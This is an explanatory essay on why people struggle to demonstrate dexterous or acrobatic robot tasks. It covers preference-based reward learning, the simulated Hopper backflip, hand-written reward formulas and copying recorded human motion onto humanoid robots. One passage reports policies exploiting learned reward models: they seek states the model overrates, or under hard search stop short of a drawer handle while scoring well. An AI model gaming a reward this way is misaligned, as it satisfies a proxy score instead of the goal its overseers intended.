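# Why human demonstrations become costly or infeasible for dexterous, high-dimensional and superhuman tasks

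## What a demonstration requires and what a comparison requires

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a person performs a task, or steers the machine through it, and the machine learns from the recording. These methods need little programming and let people use skills they already have, but somebody has to be able to give the demonstration. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train machines on human judgement instead of performance. In one well-known method, people watch two attempts by the machine and say which is better.

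The argument for it runs as follows.

1. A machine that learns from demonstrations needs someone who can produce the behaviour, either with their own body or by controlling the machine.
2. For some tasks, nobody can.
3. People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot produce. Someone who has never done a backflip can still tell a clean one from a fall.
4. So people can judge the machine's own attempts, and the machine can learn from their judgements.

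Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this argument and then used the method to teach a simulated robot a backflip. They wanted a way to train machines on tasks where people can "recognize" the behaviour they want but not demonstrate it. Their example was controlling a robot with many joints and a body very unlike ours.

The argument is persuasive, but "nobody can demonstrate it" groups together several obstacles with different causes. Recognising good behaviour is also not enough to train a machine, because the machine first has to do something worth judging.

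### The basic terms

The machine learns a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A policy for picking up a cup takes in the camera image and the current angles of the arm's joints, and outputs the next angles. A demonstration is a recording from which the machine can learn a policy. *Combining Context Awareness and Planning to Learn Behavior Trees from Demonstration* (Gustavsson, Iovino and colleagues, 2021) lists three ways to make one. A person can move the robot by hand, control it live through a joystick, glove, headset or matching device (teleoperation), or do the task themselves while sensors track their body.

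Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce a person's recorded actions. If the person closed the gripper around a cup, the policy learns to close it too. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the person's goal. If a driver slows down near every pedestrian, it infers that keeping clear of pedestrians matters and expresses that as a score. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy on the score by trial and error, for example by running a simulated car thousands of times and reinforcing the actions that raised its total score.

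A comparison is a person's answer to the question which of two behaviours is better, and each recorded answer is one label. The person usually judges two clips, short stretches of behaviour lasting a second or two. Nobody could answer often enough to guide the training directly, since reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of the machine's experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score behaviour. It scores every moment of a clip, and the moments add up to a total R. The predicted chance that a person will prefer clip A to clip B is then

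P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If clips A and B have equal total scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. That chance rises to 73% if A's total is one point higher and to 95% if it is three points higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score highly. If people keep choosing the clip in which the robot stays upright, upright postures earn higher scores and the policy shifts towards them.

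A machine's degrees of freedom are the independent movements it can make, roughly one per joint. A door has one and many robot arms have seven. Joints that move together count as one for control. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes a widely used hand with twelve degrees of freedom, only six of which are active, meaning that its motors drive them independently. An operator has to command only the active ones.

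### Why demonstrations fail

Some robots have bodies that no human body matches. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) worked with a four-legged robot in *DAPPER*, and a person has nothing that moves like its hind legs. Roboticists call this mismatch the correspondence problem. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) defines it as the question of whether what the human demonstrator senses and does matches what the robot would sense and do.

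Even a robot hand with five fingers can differ from the operator's in thumb design, friction, motor strength or delay. Engineers partly compensate with retargeting, which converts recorded human movement into joint movements that a differently built robot can make. But mechanical differences still prevent full reproduction of human motion, according to a systematic test of retargeting methods that Pei cites.

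In other cases the controls have fewer inputs than the robot has joints. A joystick that tilts along two axes supplies two numbers at a time, but an arm with seven joints needs seven, so the operator must switch between groups of joints or leave part of the motion to software. Moving the robot by hand avoids the correspondence problem, because the recording is already in the robot's own joint angles. But Gustavsson and colleagues point out that a person can move only so many joints and so much weight. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes robot arms with many joints as often too difficult to operate manually.

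A machine can also move too fast, or be too unstable, for a person to control. The policy that Kadokawa and colleagues trained set new joint targets 50 times a second. Someone who needs a fifth of a second to react would miss ten of them before moving, and a robot that is tipping over may need correcting sooner. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) ran simulations, mostly of road traffic, where a human expert was supposed to take over when the policy went wrong. The expert sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash, partly because of slow reactions and partly because experts waited to see whether the policy would recover.

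People can perform some tasks, but not well enough to provide the demonstrations needed. Imitation learning minimises the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's, so a policy that imitates perfectly also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. If a machine is meant to outperform every person, no human can demonstrate the performance required. Inverse reinforcement learning partly addresses this problem, because a policy trained on the inferred goal may pursue it better than the demonstrator did. However, this only works if the demonstrations reveal the goal, and they can be misleading. For example, Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

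Even when a demonstration is possible, it can cost too much. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that teleoperation labour in North America costs about $290 per usable hour of data, or between $190 and $520 depending on the assumptions, excluding the robot. A full-service quote from China was about $117 an hour. These figures come from a team promoting a cheaper simulated alternative, so they should be treated with some caution, but *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) also suggests that teleoperation is expensive. It required two people and produced 38 recorded episodes per person-hour, compared with 214 when one person filmed the task done by hand. Prices rise further where, as Zhu and colleagues note, skilled human experts are scarce.

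The remedy depends on the obstacle. A better glove can capture more joints and lower the price of an hour of data, but it doesn't help when the robot has four legs or the task requires better performance than any person can achieve.

### Hard to demonstrate is not the same as hard to specify

These obstacles are separate from the difficulty of writing the goal down as a formula, though people often confuse the two. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations if someone can supply the score. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how to compute a suitable score from the robot's sensors. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what anybody wanted. Yet most adults could demonstrate how to clean a table.

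A person can't easily demonstrate how a simulated creature should run forwards, because nobody has its body. But the simulator already tracks the creature's speed, so a one-line formula can reward it for running forwards.

Comparisons are most clearly useful when people can neither demonstrate a task nor write a formula to score it. Kadokawa and colleagues argue that ordinary users face this problem with the gait of a four-legged robot. To demonstrate the gait, they would have to know the desired motion in advance and be good at operating the robot. A formula would need many separate terms and an expert to tune them. A non-expert can still watch two videos and choose the one they prefer. But if a formula can score the task, the machine can practise using that score without a human judge, so being unable to demonstrate a task is not by itself a reason to collect comparisons.

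### What comparisons need

Comparisons only work if the machine produces behaviour worth comparing. An untrained policy acts at random, and *B-Pref* (2021) notes that clips of such a policy vary so little that a teacher cannot convey much by choosing between them. Progress then depends on exploration, the learner's search for behaviour it has not yet tried, because the teacher can rank the behaviours the learner finds but cannot supply new ones.

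An experiment in *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much comparisons can improve a robot's behaviour once demonstrations have given it a start. A large pretrained robot policy succeeded 0% of the time at putting a cube on a plate, so the researchers first trained it on 100 demonstrations. Three rounds of selecting the preferred attempts, 150 attempts in all, then raised the height to which the arm lifted the object from 10.7 to 19.8 centimetres. Nobody had demonstrated the higher path. The policy learned it in stages, as each round of selection made slightly higher lifts common enough to choose from in the next.

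The difference between the clips must also be visible. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. An answer would halve the range of possible speeds, but no human passenger could give one. The same problem is common in less contrived comparisons. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CLARIFY*, describe how people struggle to give a clear preference between very similar clips, which wastes labels. *SENIOR* (2025) warns that clips in which the robot barely moves can lead to wrong labels as well as useless ones.

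Finally, the judge must know which behaviour is better, which may be unclear even when the difference is visible, as when one clip is faster and the other safer. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that a single overall choice is ambiguous in such cases. They let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the attempts on each one. Across six tasks, the resulting policies beat those trained on success labels or on single overall choices by 38 percentage points, which suggests that a single overall choice leaves out much of what the judge knows.

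Kadokawa and colleagues measured how often people cannot choose between two videos of a robot walking. They showed five participants 105 pairs of videos, together with a reference video of the desired posture, and asked which walk was closer to it. Participants could also answer that they were unable to decide, and they did so about 60% of the time when the two walks were almost equally close to the target. Such walks can still look different, since one robot may stand too high and the other too low. The undecided answers disappeared as the gap in quality grew. When participants did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the hardest pairs. The test was small, and participants could see the desired posture. People judging from an idea in their heads may well do worse.

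Zhu and colleagues note that most research on robots and human preferences uses synthetic labels because human labels cost too much. A program with access to the true score makes these comparisons, so it can distinguish scores as close as 24.9 and 25.1. Success with synthetic labels therefore shows that a learner can use correct answers, but not whether people could have given them.

### One second of a 22-joint hand

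Suppose someone wants to teach a robot hand to turn a screwdriver around in its palm. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) teleoperated a hand with 22 degrees of freedom at 30 commands a second. At that rate, each second of demonstration contains 22 × 30 = 660 numbers, and a ten-second attempt contains 6,600. *DexArena* (2026) also used a 22-joint hand and recorded it together with its arm at 20 steps a second, with 29 numbers a step, or 580 numbers a second.

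A person comparing two clips of the hand, each two seconds long, gives one answer and supplies none of the clips' combined 2,640 joint commands. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per answer on average, and the participants in the walking test took about seven.

A glove or camera system reads the operator's finger positions and software converts them into the 660 numbers a second, so that figure exaggerates the operator's effort. *DexPort* (2026) reduces the work further by letting the operator choose from a small set of finger skills while the device fills in the joint commands. The figure does measure how many values have to be right. Li and colleagues point out that copying finger positions ignores the forces between hand and object, so the object often slips or falls even when the operator moved correctly.

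A comparison takes less effort to give than a demonstration, but it also tells the learner far less. Bıyık and colleagues note that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. If the reward model already gives clip A a 90% chance of being preferred, the answer carries less than half a bit on average. The 660 numbers in the demonstration are partly redundant, since each command is nearly the same as the one before, but they still show a whole course of action that the learner would otherwise have to find by exploration.

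Comparisons can sometimes be more informative than demonstrations. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives an artificial decision problem in which the ranking of the two reverses under some conditions. Bıyık and colleagues recommend using both where both are available. In their model, it is most efficient to collect demonstrations first, for a rough idea of what the person wants, and then ask for comparisons to settle what the demonstrations left open.

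## The simulated backflip taught by 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind published their method in June 2017. Their first aim was to teach behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate. They also wanted the method to be usable by people without technical training, to work on large problems and to take little of anyone's time. They mentioned their example of a robot with many joints and a non-human body only in a parenthesis.

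Akrour and colleagues had already published versions of the basic idea in 2011 and 2012, and Wilson and colleagues published another in 2012. Akrour's group asked people to compare whole attempts at movement tasks with four degrees of freedom, and assumed that the score was a weighted sum of hand-written features. Wilson's group compared short clips, but used a program to judge them. Christiano and colleagues also used short clips, but had people judge them and replaced the hand-written features with neural networks. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, but used less than ten times as much human time, because a short clip takes only seconds to judge.

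### How the method works

Three processes run at the same time.

1. The policy moves the robot in a simulator, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its total score from the reward model.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trains on all the answers so far, so that its scores fit them.

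The policy goes on practising while the person is still deciding, and the scores it practises on change as new answers come in.

In the robot tasks, each clip lasted 1.5 seconds. The person could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the system discarded pairs that the person could not judge. The team also tried single frames, but these would have required far more comparisons to get the same result. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while the time per answer for longer clips grew in proportion to their length. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which this proportional growth held.

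A quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy. The person then answered less and less often, and the rate had halved by two million simulation steps. This schedule gave the reward model initial data to learn from and left some comparisons for behaviour the policy would discover later.

To decide which pairs to show, the team trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had all three models predict the winner of each, and kept the pairs whose predictions differed most. When the predictions match, a person's answer usually adds little information. The team called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

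The choice of pairs matters because correct answers can still fail to teach the intended behaviour. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk. At first it mostly falls over. If the person only confirms that standing is better than lying on the ground, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forwards against lying still.

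### From answers to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, predicts the choice between two clips from their total scores. Chess ratings use a similar idea to estimate each player's chance of winning from the gap between the two players' ratings.

Suppose clip A's scores add up to 2 and clip B's to 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 about 2.72, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Totals of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and the team rescaled them to have an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on them.

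People also press the wrong key sometimes, however obvious the right answer is. The team assumed that 10% of answers were random, which changes the predicted chance P to

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5.

The allowance lowers the 73% in the example only to 71%, but it matters when the gap is large. If A's total is ten points higher than B's, the original formula gives A a 99.995% chance, and the adjusted one gives it 95%. During training, the reward model's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's answer. If the person picks B by mistake, the penalty is about 10 under the original formula and about 3 under the adjusted one. Without the allowance, a few mistakes could change the scores a lot.

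The 10% was an assumption, but later measurements make it look reasonable. Kompatscher and colleagues had ten people with experience of reinforcement learning compare clips of a simulated hopping robot, and 12.8% of their answers were wrong. Random answers are right half the time, so allowing for 10% random answers implies an error rate of about 5% on obvious pairs. Pairs that were hard to tell apart could account for the remaining errors.

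### What the robots learned

The team first tried the method on eight standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, reaching for a target and running. Each task already had a formula for scoring success, which the team hid from the learner and used only to measure results. They also removed the rule that ends an attempt when the robot falls, since the learner could have inferred from it that falling was bad.

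For each task, people supplied 700 labels. The team compared the results with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the hidden formula. They reported that 700 labels were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the formula. The team suggested that the learned score rewarded behaviour that usually comes before success, which made gradual improvement easier.

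These human results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each comes from a single training run, while the other results are averages of five, and training on learned scores was less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning. An author provided the labels for two of the eight tasks. On the hopping task, progress was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule.

Human labels clearly beat synthetic ones on one task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot should run to the right. The researchers had instructed the contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. The hidden formula also rewarded staying upright, but in a less useful way. So the human labels' advantage apparently came from the priority in the instructions, and it is weak evidence that the contractors noticed something a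 formula could not express.

The team also tested collecting all the labels at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and policies trained on it could behave bizarrely. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that this happens because the policy keeps exploring and reaches situations nobody has judged. The reward model has to extrapolate there, and if its estimate is too high, the policy learns to seek those situations out.

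*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports the same problem in software that searches through possible movements for the ones that a learned score rates highest. When the score was learned from crowd workers' answers, searching harder lowered the true result from 480 points to 262 for a simulated cheetah and from 468 to 356 for a hopper. With a perfect score, searching harder raised the cheetah's result from 884 to 980, so the learned score had caused the drop. The hopper's result got worse even with a perfect score, partly because the software searched only 20 steps ahead and missed falls that came later.

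Careful labelling did not solve this either. In a drawer-opening task from the same experiments, people's answers matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they decided. Yet under hard search, the robot arm stopped about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. So a reward model can predict people's choices very well and still be a bad training target.

### The backflip itself

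After the standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots behaviours that had no ready-made reward formula. The Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour, or under four seconds each. The Half-Cheetah learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. The paper's results on Atari games were more mixed.

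The hour covers only the person's time. During it, the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The 900 pairs of clips add up to 45 minutes of video, so the person saw about 1% of what the robot did.

On a physical robot, those 70 hours would be a serious obstacle. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built a 12-kilogram, one-legged robot and taught it a front flip. Landing impacts broke a gear in early tests. They trained the policy in simulation and moved it to the robot, which worked only because the simulator included the real motors' limits. A policy trained without those limits could flip in its own simulator, but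 it landed before completing the turn once the researchers added them.

### Was it impossible to demonstrate?

The backflip has become the standard example of a task that people can judge but not demonstrate, though it is a poor illustration of the difficulty of controlling many joints. The Hopper has four body parts and three hinges, so a controller has to supply three numbers at each step. Its full state takes eleven numbers, according to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023). An ordinary robot arm has more than twice as many joints as the Hopper, and the robot hand in the screwdriver example has 22.

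The Hopper's body is a more plausible obstacle. It has one leg and no arms, so it can't directly copy a gymnast's movements. Speed is another obstacle. The flip that Kang and colleagues designed for their robot lasts two seconds, with about half a second in the air. A person steering the robot live would have time to react only two or three times before it landed.

But a simulator can run slowly and return to an earlier moment, so a patient person with three sliders might be able to produce a backflip a fraction of a second at a time. Christiano and colleagues did not report trying this or any other kind of demonstration. Their experiment shows that comparisons were enough to teach the backflip, but not whether they were necessary. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later experiment that began with a demonstration, in which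 a Hopper learned to backflip from a video.

### A formula that took two hours to write

Christiano and colleagues wrote in their paper that it was unclear how to write a reward formula for behaviour like the backflip. Yet the announcement from OpenAI contains one. The team had spent two hours writing it, and it worked. In ordinary notation it is

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05s),

where b is how fast the top of the robot rotates backwards, h is its height and s is how fast it travels backwards. The term m measures how hard the motors are driving the joints: it multiplies each motor command by the speed of the joint and adds up the three results.

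Because b multiplies everything else, a robot that does not rotate earns no reward, however high it jumps. Height increases the reward for rotating. If m and s are zero, the same spin earns 1.3b at a height of 1 and 1.6b at a height of 2, or 23% more. The robot therefore earns more by spinning in the air than by rolling along the ground.

The team found the flip that took two hours of expert work "a lot less elegant" than the one they trained by answering easy comparison questions for an hour. This is not strong evidence, because they were judging two animations and had trained one of them on their own taste. Getting a flip they preferred with less time and expertise is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than being able to teach something that no formula could.

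*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) later used the language model GPT-4 to write the reward formula as code from a short description of the task and the simulated robot. The Hopper trained on it did a backflip in all 100 test attempts, as judged by the researchers from videos. A front flip worked 99 times out of 100. Nobody supplied a demonstration or a comparison for either. OpenAI's formula had been public since 2017, so GPT-4 may have been trained on it, but a user still no longer needs to be an expert to get a usable formula for this task.

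However, reward formulas for flips can go wrong, as Kang and colleagues found when they designed one for their front flip. They trained a separate policy on each of three ways of rewarding rotation in the air and used the third on the physical robot.

- **Speed of the thigh's rotation.** The robot pumped its knee quickly and never left the ground. The thigh reached 8.7 radians a second (a full turn is about 6.3 radians), but the calf moved the opposite way and the body as a whole did not turn.
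- **Angular momentum of the whole body.** The robot took off but kept its leg stretched out, which made it hard to spin quickly. It reached 4.8 radians a second and did not complete the flip.
- **Rotation speed of the whole body.** The robot jumped and then folded its knee, as a diver tucks in their legs. Its rotation sped up from 7.4 to 10.6 radians a second, and it completed the flip.

OpenAI's formula resembles the first of these because it rewards the rotation of one body part, but it worked on the simulated Hopper. Whether a formula works can depend on details of the robot that its writer hasn't considered. A person watching the first robot pump its knee would have seen immediately that it wasn't flipping. This is a better argument for human judges than the claim that nobody can write the formula.

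Experts have continued to write reward formulas for harder flips. *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for a simulated humanoid's backflip, using a hand-designed reward and a supporting force that helps the robot early in training and then fades away. The researchers noted that the backflip was sensitive to reward tuning, and they trained an extra, manually tuned version for a fair comparison.

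People can also judge formulas by their results. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), researchers generated several candidate reward formulas to make a humanoid jump. Without human feedback, the robot usually lifted one leg and got just far enough off the ground to count as jumping. When a volunteer watched the results and chose between them, the robot learned to bend its legs and lower its body before take-off. Of 20 people who saw both kinds of jump, 17 preferred the one that the volunteer had guided. The two systems also searched for formulas differently, so the volunteer's choices may not explain the whole difference. But this method needs far fewer human answers than training a reward model from scratch, because each answer selects a whole formula.

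### Who gave the answers, and how many were needed

The researchers who designed the experiment also labelled the backflip clips. They knew how the learning worked and could favour clips that showed useful steps towards a flip, even when the clips showed no flip yet. So the experiment did not test whether the method met their aim of letting non-experts teach the machine new behaviour.

White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing it. Six people who did not know the simulator each had 30 minutes to teach the Hopper a backflip through comparisons. They first watched sample videos of good and bad behaviour. The best resulting policy learned to backflip, but the researchers describe only that one, so it is unclear how many of the six people succeeded. Across all the tasks, participants made 8.7 comparisons a minute, which would come to about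 260 in 30 minutes.

The same six people also taught the backflip by rating single clips as good or bad. Ratings were faster, at 14 a minute across the tasks, and the researchers thought the best flip from ratings looked more like what they wanted. Christiano and colleagues had chosen comparisons because they found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Consistency may be much less of a problem when there are only two possible ratings. Teaching the backflip required human judgement, which could be collected through either comparisons or ratings.

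Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, taught the Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons instead of 900. They made two main changes.

Before asking any questions, they let the robot explore and rewarded it for reaching states unlike those it had already visited, so the first clips a person saw were varied enough to be worth comparing. Whenever the reward model changed, they also rescored all of the robot's past experience and reused it, whereas the 2017 method had to keep gathering new experience.

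By contrast, the 2017 method produced a single backflip when it was rerun with 350 labels for the 2019 video experiment. The large differences in these numbers suggest that most of the 900 answers went to helping an inefficient learner find a flip, and that explaining what a flip is takes far fewer.

### The double backflip

A double backflip looks like a harder test of the 2017 reward model, which scores each moment from the robot's current state and action alone. Halfway through the second rotation, the Hopper could have the same posture, height and speed as halfway through the first. The model would then have to score both moments the same, so it has no direct way to count rotations.

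Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, built a reward model that takes earlier movement into account. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The score for each moment depends on everything in the clip up to that point. The model also gives each moment a weight w, which multiplies its score r, so that a clip's total becomes

R(A) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ.

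A decisive moment, such as a fall, can then count for more than an uneventful one. In a maze task, the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped onto its back.

For the double backflip, the Hopper first explored by itself for 10,000 steps, as in the method of Lee and colleagues. The researchers then answered 300 comparisons in three equal rounds, after which the robot could do double backflips. It failed to learn them with a reward model that looked only at the current moment, and the team concluded that the reward had to reflect the number of rotations. They again gave the labels themselves, arguing that control tasks need better feedback than crowd workers usually provide, although the hope in 2017 had been that anyone could be the teacher.

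A more recent experiment casts doubt on whether memory is necessary. Kompatscher and colleagues also taught the Hopper a double backflip, and they describe reward models with two layers of 64 units, the same size as in 2017, and no mechanism for remembering earlier moments. They changed the questions put to the person, who sees a map of the robot's recent behaviour with similar clips close together, selects two groups of clips and marks one group as better. The software turns each answer into several preferences, creating eight pairs if one group has eight clips and the other five. The team produced 1,032 preferences this way in 34 minutes, and the robot learned the double backflip.

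One possible explanation is that the robot does not need to count. If it jumps high enough and spins fast enough, it will turn twice before it lands. Height and spin are both visible at every moment, so a simple reward model could teach the double backflip by rewarding more of each. Memory may still reduce the number of answers needed, since 300 were enough for Kim and colleagues. But the two experiments used different questions and training methods, and neither team reported how often its robot completed the flip. To settle this, someone would have to train both kinds of reward model on the same answers, increase the number well beyond 300, and count the double backflips over several runs.

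## Copying recorded human movement

The backflip is the standard example of a task that people can judge but not demonstrate, because nobody can do one in the Hopper's body. But a gymnast can do a backflip in their own body. If a machine can learn from a recording of the gymnast, then some people can demonstrate the task, which calls the example into question.

### From a gymnast to a robot

Converting a recording of a person for a robot usually takes four steps.

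1. Record the movement. The performer wears sensors or markers, or software estimates the positions of their joints from an ordinary video. The result is a series of poses, each giving the angles of the body's joints at one moment.
2. Retarget the poses. Software looks for the joint angles that bring the robot closest to each pose. Because the robot's limbs have different lengths, copying the angles exactly puts its hands and feet in the wrong places, and correcting the hands and feet changes the angles.
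3. Repair the result. A converted pose may put a foot below the floor or bend a joint further than the robot can.
4. Practise in simulation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to follow the poses without falling over.

The repairs matter because small faults can make a movement impossible to follow. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) compares several ways of retargeting human movement to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. With one of them, a joint near its limit can suddenly snap to a different angle. Other recordings are unsuitable from the start. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) uses a test set of 136 clips in which body parts pass through each other, a support is missing or the movement doesn't fit the robot's body. A support is missing if, for example, the recording shows someone sitting but leaves out the chair.

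Practice is necessary because a recording contains poses but no motor commands. A picture of a gymnast in mid-air shows the angle of the knees but not how hard the legs pushed off, and a heavier body would have needed a harder push. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) tested this with two simulated bodies, a 45-kilogram humanoid and the 170-kilogram robot Atlas. They copied the humanoid's joint rotations to Atlas unchanged. When they ran the humanoid's backflip policy on Atlas, it scored 0.014 out of a possible 1. A new policy trained on Atlas from the same recording scored 0.63, which suggests that the poses were useful to both bodies but each needed its own commands.

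### Practising a recorded backflip

*DeepMimic* turned the recording into a score for reinforcement learning. At each moment,

reward = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speeds + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × centre of mass.

Each term is 1 when the simulated body matches the recording exactly and falls towards 0 as the two diverge. The pose term, for example, is exp(−2 × E), where E is the sum of the squared errors of all the joints, with each error measured in radians. If one joint is half a radian off (about 29 degrees) and the rest are perfect, E is 0.25 and the pose term is 0.61.

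Peng and colleagues used the same formula for backflips, cartwheels, kicks and walking. It only measures the distance from a recorded movement, whereas the formula that OpenAI spent two hours writing had to describe one particular movement. Anyone who can find a recording can therefore skip describing the movement in a formula, which Christiano and colleagues thought so difficult.

The backflip recording lasted 1.75 seconds, but the policy trained on it for 72 million steps at 30 steps a second, or about four weeks of simulated time. It learned the flip only because each attempt started at a random point in the recording, often with the body already in the air. When every attempt started from the ground, the policy had to master the jump before it could be rewarded for turning over, and it learned a small, upright backwards hop instead.

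The hop scored 0.73 and the real flip 0.79, a small gap for a difference that anyone watching would have seen immediately. When the score comes from matching a recording, people don't have to supply it, but someone should still watch the resulting movement.

### Backflips from YouTube

Motion-capture equipment is expensive, and motion-capture recordings of gymnasts are much rarer than videos of them. *SFV* (Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the equipment with two programs that estimate a person's pose from each frame of a video. One finds the joints in the flat image, and the other estimates their rotations in three dimensions. Both had been trained mostly on pictures of upright people and worked poorly on acrobats, so the team retrained them on rotated copies of the pictures. The team then fitted one smooth movement to the two sets of estimates and trained a policy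 to imitate it in simulation.

A simulated humanoid learned more than 20 skills from video, including backflips from two separate YouTube clips, each about two seconds long. The training used no human ratings or comparisons. The researchers chose clips with one performer and a mostly stationary camera. The backflip transferred less well to a simulated Atlas robot, scoring 0.32 compared with 0.74 on the humanoid.

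Pose estimation doesn't help much with the Hopper, which has no counterpart for most of a gymnast's joints. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, a person instead judged how closely the Hopper's movement resembled the demonstration, a six-second YouTube video of someone doing a backflip. For each rating, the person saw about 0.3 seconds of the video next to a clip of the Hopper and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. A network trained on these ratings then served as the reward model.

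The Hopper learned a backflip from this one video and 365 ratings, 200 of which the person gave while the robot was still moving at random. In effect, the person did the retargeting by deciding what a one-legged version of each moment should look like. The network only roughly approximated the person's judgment, and in a preliminary test it predicted the exact rating only about 42% of the time.

The researchers also tested using a video of another simulated Hopper as the demonstration. After 350 ratings, the learner did two flips in eight seconds, as many as the Hopper in the video and one more than the 2017 method managed with 350 comparisons. The extra flip is weak evidence against comparisons because the researchers counted only each method's best attempt, and the person giving ratings could refer to a finished backflip.

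This test is also limited because its demonstration depended on an existing formula for the task. The researchers made the video by training a Hopper on OpenAI's formula. Under that formula, the copy earned about 3,400 points, far below the 19,900 for the Hopper in the video but above the 2,100 for the one trained on comparisons.

The YouTube result is more relevant to the original argument. It shows that a human demonstration can be useful for a body very unlike ours, but only when a person judges how to apply it to that body. The result required both the demonstration and that judgement.

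### What real humanoids can now copy

The 2018 experiments took place entirely in simulation. By 2025, several teams had transferred recorded movements to real robots. *ASAP* (2025) describes policies that were trained in simulation and then adapted to the physics of a real Unitree G1. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) reports jumping spins, sprinting and cartwheels.

Two teams published success rates for acrobatics on the G1 in 2026. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the robot's manufacturer, trained a separate expert policy for each movement, then trained a single policy to reproduce all the experts' movements. In *Extreme-RGMT*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on about three hours of movement, then gave it extra practice on the roughly 17 minutes that were hardest for it. Their policy adds a correction to each of the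 robot's 29 recorded joint angles 50 times a second.

| Team | What the robot followed | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Recorded flips | 55 | 96% |
| Wang and colleagues | All recorded movements, including flips | 157 | 91% |
| Ma and colleagues | Recorded acrobatics | 20 | 90% |
| Ma and colleagues | Acrobatics by a live performer | 20 | 85% |
| Ma and colleagues | Walking, crawling, exercises and jumps by a live performer | 20 | 100% |

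Wang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the robot finished the movement without human intervention or a safety shutdown, so their figures don't measure how good the movement looked. The robot had also been trained on these movements in simulation. The live acrobatics are a harder test because they were not in the training data and each performance differed slightly.

A flip is hard to steer with a joystick because it happens so fast. In the live tests, performers instead wore a suit with motion sensors and did the movements themselves, including a standing tucked flip. They supplied the poses while the policy handled balance and landing, so nobody had to react to the robot.

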